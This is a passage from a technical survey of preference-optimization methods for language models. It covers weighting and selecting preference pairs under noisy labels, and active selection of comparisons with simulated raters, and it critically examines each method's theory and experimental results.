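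MixDPO also does not help with the contradicted pairs. The dataset's labels follow the ratings, so the chosen response is never rated below the rejected one, and the method cannot detect a wrong label.

### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. They define the preference variance of a prompt $x$ as

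$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j}\big[\,p(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are two responses sampled from the model and $p$ is the predicted probability that the first is better. In practice they sample five responses and compute $p$ from the scores of a separate reward model. Every pair counts in both orders, so the average of $p$ is always one half and the variance cannot exceed 0.25.

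If three responses score 0.2, 0 and −0.2, the preference probabilities are all close to one half and their variance is 0.005. If the scores are 2, 0 and −2, the variance is 0.17. Preference variance is therefore high when the reward model's scores differ clearly and low when the model is uncertain, which is the opposite of what the name may suggest. Selecting for high variance resembles selecting for large score gaps, which developers can also do before they buy labels.

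Ranking prompts by preference variance differs from ranking them by their largest score gap when one response is an outlier. Suppose four responses score 0 and the fifth scores −8. The largest gap is 8, but only 4 of the 10 pairs show any difference, and the preference variance is 0.10. If instead three responses score 3 and two score 0, the largest gap is 3, but 6 of the 10 pairs differ and the preference variance is 0.12. Guo and colleagues compared the two rules on two datasets with three reward models. Preference variance gave a higher length-controlled win rate in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

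They justify the method with a bound on the DPO gradient for a prompt:

$$\|\nabla_\theta L(x)\| \le C(x,\theta)\,\mathrm{PVar}_\theta(x)^{1/3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ uses DPO's implicit rewards, and $C$ depends on $\beta$, the response length and the network. The cube root comes from splitting the pairs by whether their probabilities are within $c$ of one half. Pairs within $c$ contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of pairs further away is at most $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$. The sum of the two terms is smallest when $c$ is proportional to the cube root of the variance.

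A high-variance prompt can still have a small gradient, because the bound is only an upper limit. A large gradient does not make a prompt useful either, since the gradient is also large when the model confidently disagrees with the label. The bound also grows only with the cube root of the variance, so in the example with three responses, the variance differs by a factor of 36 but the bound by only 3.3, if $C$ is the same.

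The bound also has a problem at the start of training, when every implicit gap is zero and so is $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$. It implies that the gradient is zero, but DPO learns from its first step. The bound can hold there only if the updates cancel on average, as they would with random labels.

A second version of the bound uses the variance from the separate reward model and adds error terms, one of which is twice the largest disagreement between the two reward functions over all responses. A disagreement of 0.2 on a single response adds 0.4, which is more than the maximum possible variance. The theory therefore gives little support for the method, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

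In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained each of two models three times, using the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest variance. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
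|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

High-variance selection beat random selection in all four settings, by 1.9 points on average. It also scored higher in all four comparisons on Arena-Hard, by 1.7 points on average.

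Another experiment used UltraFeedback's original response pairs and labels. Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.3% when trained on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance, and 32.5% when trained on the full dataset. On Arena-Hard, it scored 30.3% and 28.8%, respectively. Guo and colleagues present this selection method as a way to save human annotation, but Qi and colleagues list UltraFeedback's preferences as synthetic.

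This comparison has no random 10% baseline, so it does not show how much the variance score contributed. The model trained on the full dataset did at least as well after 64% of the data as it did at the end, which suggests that much of the data was redundant. However, in a similar test on UltraFeedback by Deng and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored about 6 points lower when trained on a random 10% than on the full dataset, so selecting by variance probably did help here.

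## Experiments that weight preference pairs by reliability or uncertainty

A preference pair whose label contradicts the model may be one of the most useful in the dataset, because the model learns more from a surprising example, or one of the most harmful, because the label may be wrong. Selective DPO discards many of these pairs, both useful and harmful. A developer who keeps them must decide whether to raise or lower their weight.

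Suppose a model contradicts two labels, each by 2 points:

| Question | Model prefers | Label prefers | Reward gap | DPO's gradient weight | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Canberra | −2 | 0.88 | corrects a mistake |
| 7 × 8 | 56 | 54 | −2 | 0.88 | teaches a mistake |

A weight computed from the gap alone is the same for correctly and incorrectly labeled pairs with the same gap. Whether to raise or lower that weight depends on how many of those labels are wrong, so the same weighting rule can help on one dataset and do harm on another. If the model's probabilities are accurate and 2% of all labels are flipped at random, Bayes' rule implies that 13% of the labels at a gap of −2 are flipped. That share rises to 45% if 10% of all labels are flipped, and to 65% if 20% are.

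### Early weights for responses and batches

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, addressed a different problem. Preference datasets often contain responses from other models, which the model in training would rarely write itself. WPO multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$, where

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

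The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. A token with probability 0.05 contributes a factor of 1 if 20 tokens are equally likely, but only 0.055 if one other token has a probability of 0.95. Each response's weight is the geometric mean of its tokens' factors. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves the product of their weights unchanged, so WPO's weighting cannot detect incorrect labels.

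With UltraFeedback's original labels and five seeds, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. Most of the gain came from the weight on the rejected response. Weighting by the preferred response alone did worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. The main benefit therefore seems to come from training the model away from bad responses that it would actually write.

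WPO is meant to imitate training on fresh samples from the current model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an exact correction would divide each response's current probability by its probability under the starting model. WPO omits this division, so it is a heuristic.

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adjusts $\beta$ for each batch:

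$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average implicit reward gap and $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta_0 = 0.1$, a batch 1 point above the running average gets $\beta = 0.15$, and a batch 1 point below gets 0.05. The idea came from a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, in which raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% when the two responses were close in quality, but raised it when they differed widely.

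Wu, Xie and colleagues avoided using a separate $\beta$ for each pair because it can make training unstable. Their method also resamples each batch to favour pairs with gaps near the average. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that this reduces the share of very easy pairs and of possibly mislabelled ones. The reported gains therefore reflect both weighting and selection.

### Corrections for a known share of wrong labels

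If a developer knows that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the loss can allow for it. Let $\ell(m)$ be the DPO loss at gap $m$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare an existing correction, conservative DPO (cDPO), with their own, robust DPO (rDPO):

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

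cDPO subtracts a constant from every pair's gradient weight, giving $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, while rDPO adds one, giving $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Neither method identifies which labels are wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, cDPO stops enlarging the gap $m$ at 1.39 and shrinks larger gaps, while rDPO keeps enlarging every gap. Random flips reduce the average push towards the better response by $\varepsilon$, and rDPO's constant restores exactly that amount on average.

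Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's error is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ parameters, $n$ pairs and a label flip rate of $\varepsilon$. Under this bound, rDPO needs 2.8 times as many pairs to match the guarantee for clean data when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. The proof assumes that the flip rate is known and that the model's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a normalising term. In practice, developers have to tune the flip rate on held-out data.

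*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the loss by $p^\gamma$, where $p=\sigma(m)$ is the model's predicted chance that the label is right and $\gamma = 0.05$. The table compares the resulting gradient weights. Its last column shows a simpler scheme that multiplies DPO's gradient by $p$.

| Reward gap | DPO | cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | FocalPO | DPO times $p$ |
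|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

With the value of $\gamma$ that Liu, Yu and colleagues use, FocalPO gives the highest weight to pairs with a gap of about −2.2, although they describe the peak as near zero. A pair misranked by 2 points still gets 6 times the weight of one ranked correctly by 2 points, compared with 7.4 times under DPO.

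Even so, with no artificially flipped labels, FocalPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. The opposite choice, a factor of $1-p$, did worse than DPO. But that factor raises the ratio from 7.4 to 36, a much larger change than FocalPO makes, so the comparison is better evidence against strongly favouring misranked pairs than for suppressing them.

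### When a weight is valid

Weighting can distort the preferences a model learns even when every label reports the rater's true preference. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the first of two responses. DPO learns an implicit reward gap of 1.1 between them, which reproduces the 75%. Halving the weight of every label doesn't change this gap. But if labels that contradict the model get a fifth of the usual weight, the weighted split becomes 75 to 5. The model then learns a gap of 2.7 and predicts that 94% of raters prefer the first response.

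*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, May 2026) sets out conditions that avoid this distortion. Above all, the weight for a pair of responses should not depend on which one the label favours. It should also stay within fixed bounds and follow an uncertainty score that the developer has validated and calibrated on separate data.

TUR-DPO breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the links that support them. It extracts the graph three times with slightly different settings and measures how much the versions differ, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. To this it adds a verifier model's uncertainty about the individual claims. If $\bar u$ is the average over the two responses, the pair's weight is

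$$w = \min\left\{1,\ \max\left(0.05,\ \frac{1.2}{1+\bar u}\right)\right\}.$$

An uncertainty of 1 gives a weight of 0.6. The method also uses a second score, which measures the quality of the reasoning and claims, and adds the difference in this score to the reward gap. On GSM8K, DPO scored 58.7%. Adding only the weights gave 58.9%, adding only the second score gave 60.3%, and adding both gave 62.8%. The uncertainty weights did little alone but seemed to help when combined with the second score.

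One drawback of the validity condition is that the weight cannot detect random label flips, because flipping a label does not change $\bar u$. Yet when Abas and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, TUR-DPO's GSM8K score fell only from 62.8 to 51.3, while DPO's fell from 58.7 to 42.1. The smaller reported drop is hard to explain. The second score does not account for it either, because when a flipped label favours worse reasoning, the published formula lowers the gap and so strengthens the harmful update.

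### Feedback loops

Weights based on the model's output can detect suspicious labels, but Abas and colleagues warn that they can also create a feedback loop. Labels that match the model's predictions gain weight, training makes the model more confident, and the other labels lose even more weight.

The scheme in the last column of the table above is an extreme case of this. When 75% of raters prefer one response, the average push on the gap is $(0.75-0.25)\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$. This is positive at every gap, so the gap keeps growing, whereas DPO would stop at 1.1. A 51% majority would have the same effect, but more slowly. DFT's token weights reduce variety in a similar way.

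Abas and colleagues recommend computing the weights with a frozen or delayed copy of the model and comparing them with random weights. They also suggest tracking the correlation between the weights and the model's confidence, since a rising correlation is a warning sign.

### Learning the weights

In July, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, worked out how large a correction should be. Let $q$ be the share of noisy labels that favour the first response, and let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the weights on labels for and against it. Weighted DPO then learns the gap

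$$u = \log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

If 75% of raters prefer the first response and 20% of labels are flipped, the share of labels favoring the first response, $q$, is 65%. Weighting those labels 1.6 times as heavily as labels for the second response restores the original gap of 1.1.

Qu and colleagues prove that a two-level procedure can find the right ratio. The inner level trains the model with the current weights, and the outer level adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on clean preferences. The theorem assumes that the outer level has the true preference probabilities, that a pair's label does not affect its chance of entering either dataset, and that each pair can have any positive weight.

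The practical method has no clean labels. A small network computes each weight from the implicit reward gap and the sum of the two implicit rewards. To train this network, the method rewords prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, then favors weights that lead the model to keep its confident preferences on the reworded prompts. A model that is wrong on both versions of a prompt passes this test, so the theorem does not cover the method and a feedback loop is still possible.

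Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the TL;DR summaries and the HH dialogues, with 20%, 30% or 40% of labels flipped at random. They compared the learned weights with the fixed weight $p$ from the earlier table. Each cell shows the percentage of wins over ordinary DPO minus the percentage of losses, on 800 prompts with GPT-5.1 as judge.

| Labels flipped | TL;DR, fixed | TL;DR, learned | HH, fixed | HH, learned |
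|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.3 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 44.9 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 52.6 | 49.4 | 60.8 |
| 40% | 36.5 | 49.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

Both schemes clearly beat DPO in all six settings, but learning the weights brought a large further gain in only two. The differences in the other four are small enough to be chance. The method is also sensitive to the confidence threshold for using a prediction. On TL;DR with 20% flips, raising this threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 cut the margin from 47.6 to 34.3, below that of the fixed weight.

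The learned weights separated unflipped from flipped pairs least well where noise was highest. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On HH with 40% of labels flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

### A reliability weight for each pair

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, give each pair a reliability $w_i$ and set the probability of its observed label to

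$$w_i\,p_i+(1-w_i)(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is again the predicted chance that the label is right. A reliability of 1 gives ordinary DPO, one half makes the pair uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. Because a free weight for every pair could explain away any label, the method adds a penalty for departing from 1. The weight stays at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set cut.

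In the language-model experiments, the cut was 0.85 standard deviations of the reward gaps, with the standard deviation estimated in a way that resists outliers. The settings kept every reliability above one half, so the method never reversed a label. If one standard deviation is 1 point, the Australia and multiplication pairs each get a reliability of about 0.64. Each pair's gradient weight falls from 0.88 to 0.07, so the model learns little from either the correct label or the wrong one.

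The paper proves that a version of the method recovers the direction of the preferences and identifies clear-cut flips, even if a constant share of labels is flipped. The proof requires several conditions:

- The reward gap is a weighted sum of fixed features, and each label is either reliable or fully reversed.
- The typical gap grows faster than the logarithm of the number of pairs.
- The initial fit already points in nearly the right direction.
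- The cut shrinks towards zero, and each round refits the model on all the data.

Ordinary preference data is far from meeting the second condition. Even if the true preferences are known and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, the best guess about whether a label is flipped is wrong 12% of the time at a gap of 2 and 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2. Finding every flip among 20,000 pairs requires gaps of about 10, where raters would almost never disagree. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu state that the theory does not cover their language-model experiments.

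They also describe two risks of self-derived weights. First, the likelihood is the same if every label and every reliability is reversed, so the method has to start from ordinary DPO to reach the solution that treats the labels as reliable. Second, down-weighting enlarges the remaining gaps, so a fixed cutoff would flag more and more pairs. Dividing the gaps by their current spread counters this.

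The main competing method in their experiments was *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which divides each pair's loss among the possibilities that the label is correct, that it is reversed and that the pair is a tie. It too derives the shares from the model's own gaps, so it starts with ordinary DPO and stops gradients from flowing through the shares.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three seeds. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model.

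| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

The two methods that weight each pair separately kept their win rates as noise increased, but probably not because they identified the flipped labels. The reliability weights flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and when 10% of labels were flipped, 76% of the flagged pairs had unflipped labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet it did equally well.

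Both methods were also worse than DPO at predicting clean held-out preferences. With 30% of preferences flipped, accuracy was 65.3% for DPO, 61.2% with reliability weights and 61.0% for PLC-DPO. cDPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, and the lowest win rate. The higher win rates may therefore come more from a change in how the model writes than from learning the preferences better.

### Flipped labels, natural data and label savings

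Random flips are an easy kind of noise because they are unrelated to the content of the responses. In Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu's simulations, random flips mainly shrank the estimated reward gaps and barely affected which response ranked higher. The average error in the direction of the preferences was 0.383 radians for DPO and 0.378 with reliability weights.

Real raters can share a bias, such as a preference for a certain style. When the simulated label flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, the errors rose to 0.591 and 0.566. With 40% of labels flipped this way, no method recovered the direction.

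Results without added label flips, which are more relevant to ordinary datasets, are mixed. Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. In their main test on UltraFeedback, cDPO lost to DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons. In Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu's test, reliability weights improved results on unflipped labels by only 2.8 points.

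A method that tolerates bad labels does not necessarily need fewer labels. On data without flipped labels, one epoch of training with reliability weights reached a win rate of 48.8% against two epochs of DPO, while one epoch of DPO reached 37.8%. Reliability weighting could therefore nearly halve the training compute, although a higher learning rate might do the same for DPO.

Abas and colleagues report that TUR-DPO reached a 60% win rate on HH after 1.7 billion preference tokens, compared with 2.0 billion for DPO. It reached 67% after 4.8 billion, compared with 5.0 billion for DPO. By the listed sizes, their whole dataset has fewer than 200 million tokens, so these figures count repeated passes over the same labels. They also include the effect of the second score. The main comparisons give both methods the same dataset, so they do not test whether weighted training can match DPO with fewer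 labelled pairs.

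## Experiments that choose which comparisons to label, with simulated raters

A developer who chooses comparisons before anyone labels them can also avoid paying to label the rest. Three studies from 2026 tested this with models in place of human raters and got widely different results. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, matched the result of 200,000 conventionally collected labels with fewer than 20,000, partly by labelling the most uncertain pairs. Melikidze and colleagues found that labelling the most uncertain pairs produced worse language models than labelling random ones. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent difference between random pairs and pairs chosen by an entropy-based rule.

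### The labelling loop

All these experiments apply the usual active-learning loop to pairs of responses:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, often 64.
2. Generate several candidate responses to each prompt.
3. Score the possible pairs of responses with the current model, and pick one pair per prompt.
4. Ask the rater which of the two responses is better.
5. Update the model with the new labels, and start again.

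The random baseline differs only in step 3, where it picks two candidates at random. Most of the rules choose only the responses, so each prompt gets one label regardless of the rule.

Comparing several selection rules over repeated runs would take hundreds of thousands of human labels, so researchers simulate the rater. One approach scores both responses with a large reward model trained on human preferences, then draws a label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built such a simulator on Google's Gemini Pro. It predicted about 75% of held-out human labels correctly. Two labels drawn for the same comparison would agree only 62% of the time on average, as they would if raters split 74 to 26. Melikidze and colleagues instead used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters as judge. It rates each response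 from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred.

In several of these experiments, the same model supplied the labels and graded the final language model, so a method could gain by fitting that model's quirks. Simulated raters also need no more effort to answer hard questions than easy ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only for their informativeness can produce ones that people find hard to answer, so the savings in labeling effort may be smaller with human raters.

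### Two results from 2024

Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, the small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, and an ensemble of ten small networks scored them. They compared random pairs with pairs chosen by two rules that use the ensemble. Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most among the networks. Double Thompson sampling draws one network at random and takes the response it scores highest, then draws another network to get the second response, so the labels go to responses that might be the best.

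The researchers tested a reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 new responses and having the simulated rater compare that response with an ordinary one. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept measuring responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Choosing pairs at random took 30,000 labels to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

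They also checked whether the ensemble's disagreement was a meaningful estimate of uncertainty. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble predicted individual labels about as well as a single network did, but it was much better at predicting two labels jointly. A coin toss shows why joint prediction matters. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another knows only that both its sides are the same. Both give heads a 50% chance, but only the second person can predict that two tosses will match and would learn anything about the coin from seeing one toss.

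*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) used DPO without an ensemble. It labelled the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap in either direction, the opposite of choosing pairs on which the model is undecided. The idea is that the model will be confidently wrong about some of these pairs, and DPO's gradient is largest on those. With two models of about 800 million parameters, GPT-4 as rater and nine seeds, this rule raised win rates by 1 to 6 points over random choice. On film reviews, the win rate after 256 labels was 82%, compared with 76% for random pairs. Choosing prompts by the entropy of the model's responses did about as well as random choice. No rule gave an advantage from the first 128 labels, as expected when all the implicit gaps start at zero.

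Later methods also choose which comparisons to label when training the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They include Sharpe-ratio selection (Belakaria and colleagues, 2025) and ActiveDPO (Lin and colleagues, 2026). The Sharpe ratio is a financial measure that divides expected return by its variability. Asghari and colleagues call both methods promising, but the versions of this approach that they tried were not competitive with their own algorithm, which uses a separate reward model.

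### A tenfold saving with an ensemble

In a study published in March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the simulated rater.

For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm sends the rater the pair whose predicted preference varies most across an ensemble of 100 small networks:

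$$\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y)-r_z(x,y')\big)\big].$$

Here $r_z$ is the reward according to network $z$. The variance is zero if all the networks give the first response a 50% chance of winning. If five networks give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is again 50% but the variance is 0.08.

This ensemble is an epistemic neural network, a network that takes an extra input $z$ and gives a different plausible answer for each value of $z$. Each member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of two small networks that take the same language model's internal state as input. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. The trained network learns to offset the random one on pairs like those already labelled, so the members agree on them. On unfamiliar pairs, the differences between the random networks still make the predictions differ.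 The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

In one example from the study, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The rule avoids labeling pairs that differ only in wording, which random choice would sometimes do.

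The language model learns from the reward model's predictions instead of directly from the labels. For a pair $(y, y')$, the algorithm raises the log-probability of $y$ with strength

$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon.$$

It uses every pair in both orders, so without $\varepsilon$ it would push the better response up as hard as it pushes the worse one down. The small constant $\varepsilon$, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, strengthens the upward push and weakens the downward one. If $p$ is 0.7 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the strengths are 0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches unless the researchers lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier version of the model. Both remedies gave worse results than the nudge.

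### Online updating and uncertainty

The tenfold figure compares the full algorithm with offline training, which differs from it in several ways. The study included two intermediate versions:

| Version | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent to the rater | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | starting model | random | after all the labels |
| Periodic | refreshed every 25,600 labels | random | retrained at each refresh |
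| Online | current model | random 2 of 16 | after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | current model | most uncertain of 120 pairs | after every 64 labels |

Only comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of uncertainty, because the online and information-directed versions generate the same number of responses and update the language model in the same way. The information-directed version has a slightly larger reward network, but a larger network did not help the other versions. The online version is therefore the proper random baseline.

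Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four versions and conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring enormous gains. But they give a number only for the comparison with offline training, so the tenfold saving is a poor measure of how much uncertainty contributes. Part of the saving comes from labelling the current model's responses, since labels on the starting model's responses become less relevant as the model changes. Another part may come from how pairs are chosen to train the language model. The offline version uses random pairs, while the online versions mostly pair the responses the reward model scores highest with those it scores lowest.

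The saving would be valuable whatever its source. At Lambert's estimate of about $1 per human label, using 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 would save about $180,000. But a developer who already updates online can expect a smaller gain from adding an ensemble.

### Where the 1,000-fold figure comes from

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected with their algorithm would match a billion collected offline. No experiment came near these numbers. The researchers fitted the curve

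$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each algorithm, and then extended both curves. The offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the comparison.

Under the formula, the saving grows as a power of the number of labels. For it to rise from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline training. A ratio of 1.9 would give a saving of about 340 at a million labels, and a ratio of 1.5 would give about 70. Small errors in the fitted curves therefore change the projection greatly.

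The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100% as labels accumulate. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, the curves appeared to level off, which the researchers attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is a forecast that depends heavily on the shape of the curve. It would be smaller if the new algorithm's win rate levelled off sooner than the formula predicts.

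### Uncertain pairs against large gaps

Melikidze and colleagues presented their *ActiveUltraFeedback* study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. As the section on costs described, 30 different models answer each prompt, and a rule picks two of the answers for the judge. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts a range for each answer's score. The rules use these ranges in very different ways, as an invented example shows:

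| Response | Predicted score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| D | 0.0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| E | −3.0 | −3.3 to −2.7 |

InfoMax, the purest uncertainty rule, picks C and D because the chance that C wins could be anything from 8% to 97%. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, the two candidates for the best response. DeltaUCB, a new rule, picks A and E, the pair with the highest possible chance of a win. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), also new, draws a random score from each response's range and takes the response with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest, so it usually picks A and E as well. Both new rules favor pairs with a large gap in quality and use uncertainty only to explore.

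The researchers applied each rule to UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts. They then trained Tülu 3 8B on the chosen pairs in two ways, as a language model with DPO and as a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model, first on the average of four language-model benchmarks and then on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The last two columns give the judge's average scores for the responses in the chosen pairs.

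| Rule | Language model after DPO | Reward model | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | **+0.127** | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | **+0.339** | 4.71 | 2.11 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection for the language model and no different for the reward model. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain InfoMax's results, because they tried the same 12 settings for every rule that uses the ensemble, while random selection has no such settings.

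The scores of the chosen responses help to explain the result. Large recent models almost always answer well, so the ensemble has low uncertainty about them. Its uncertainty is higher for small, old models, which sometimes succeed and often fail, so InfoMax sent the judge many pairs of answers from weak models. Double Thompson sampling had the opposite problem, because it usually chose two excellent answers of nearly equal quality.

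The rules that select for large gaps produced better language models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000, which is at least a sixfold reduction. This reduction is easier to attribute to the choice of pairs than Asghari and colleagues' tenfold reduction is, because here random choice had the same candidate responses and training method.

### The delta learning hypothesis

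Melikidze and colleagues based the two new rules on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). The hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning to prefer one response to a worse one, even if neither is better than what it can already write. On this view, the model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, the "delta".

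Their simplest experiment counted headings in bold type. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 of them per response before training:

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Instruction tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

Instruction tuning moved the model towards the example, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two responses and far beyond both. The DPO-trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. A large difference between responses is therefore useful only if it is in a direction the developer wants, and DPO may exaggerate it.

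The same idea worked for general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which cost about $10,000 to label with GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

They explain the effect with a linear classifier that learns from two imperfect teachers. Suppose the better teacher's weights have a cosine of 0.5 with the true weights, and the worse teacher's have a cosine of 0.3. Subtracting the worse teacher's weights from the better teacher's leaves a component of 0.2 in the true direction. The rest of the difference is error, but in high dimensions it is mostly unrelated to the student's own errors. A student that already has a cosine of 0.8 can therefore still improve if training stops before it absorbs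 too much of the teachers' error.

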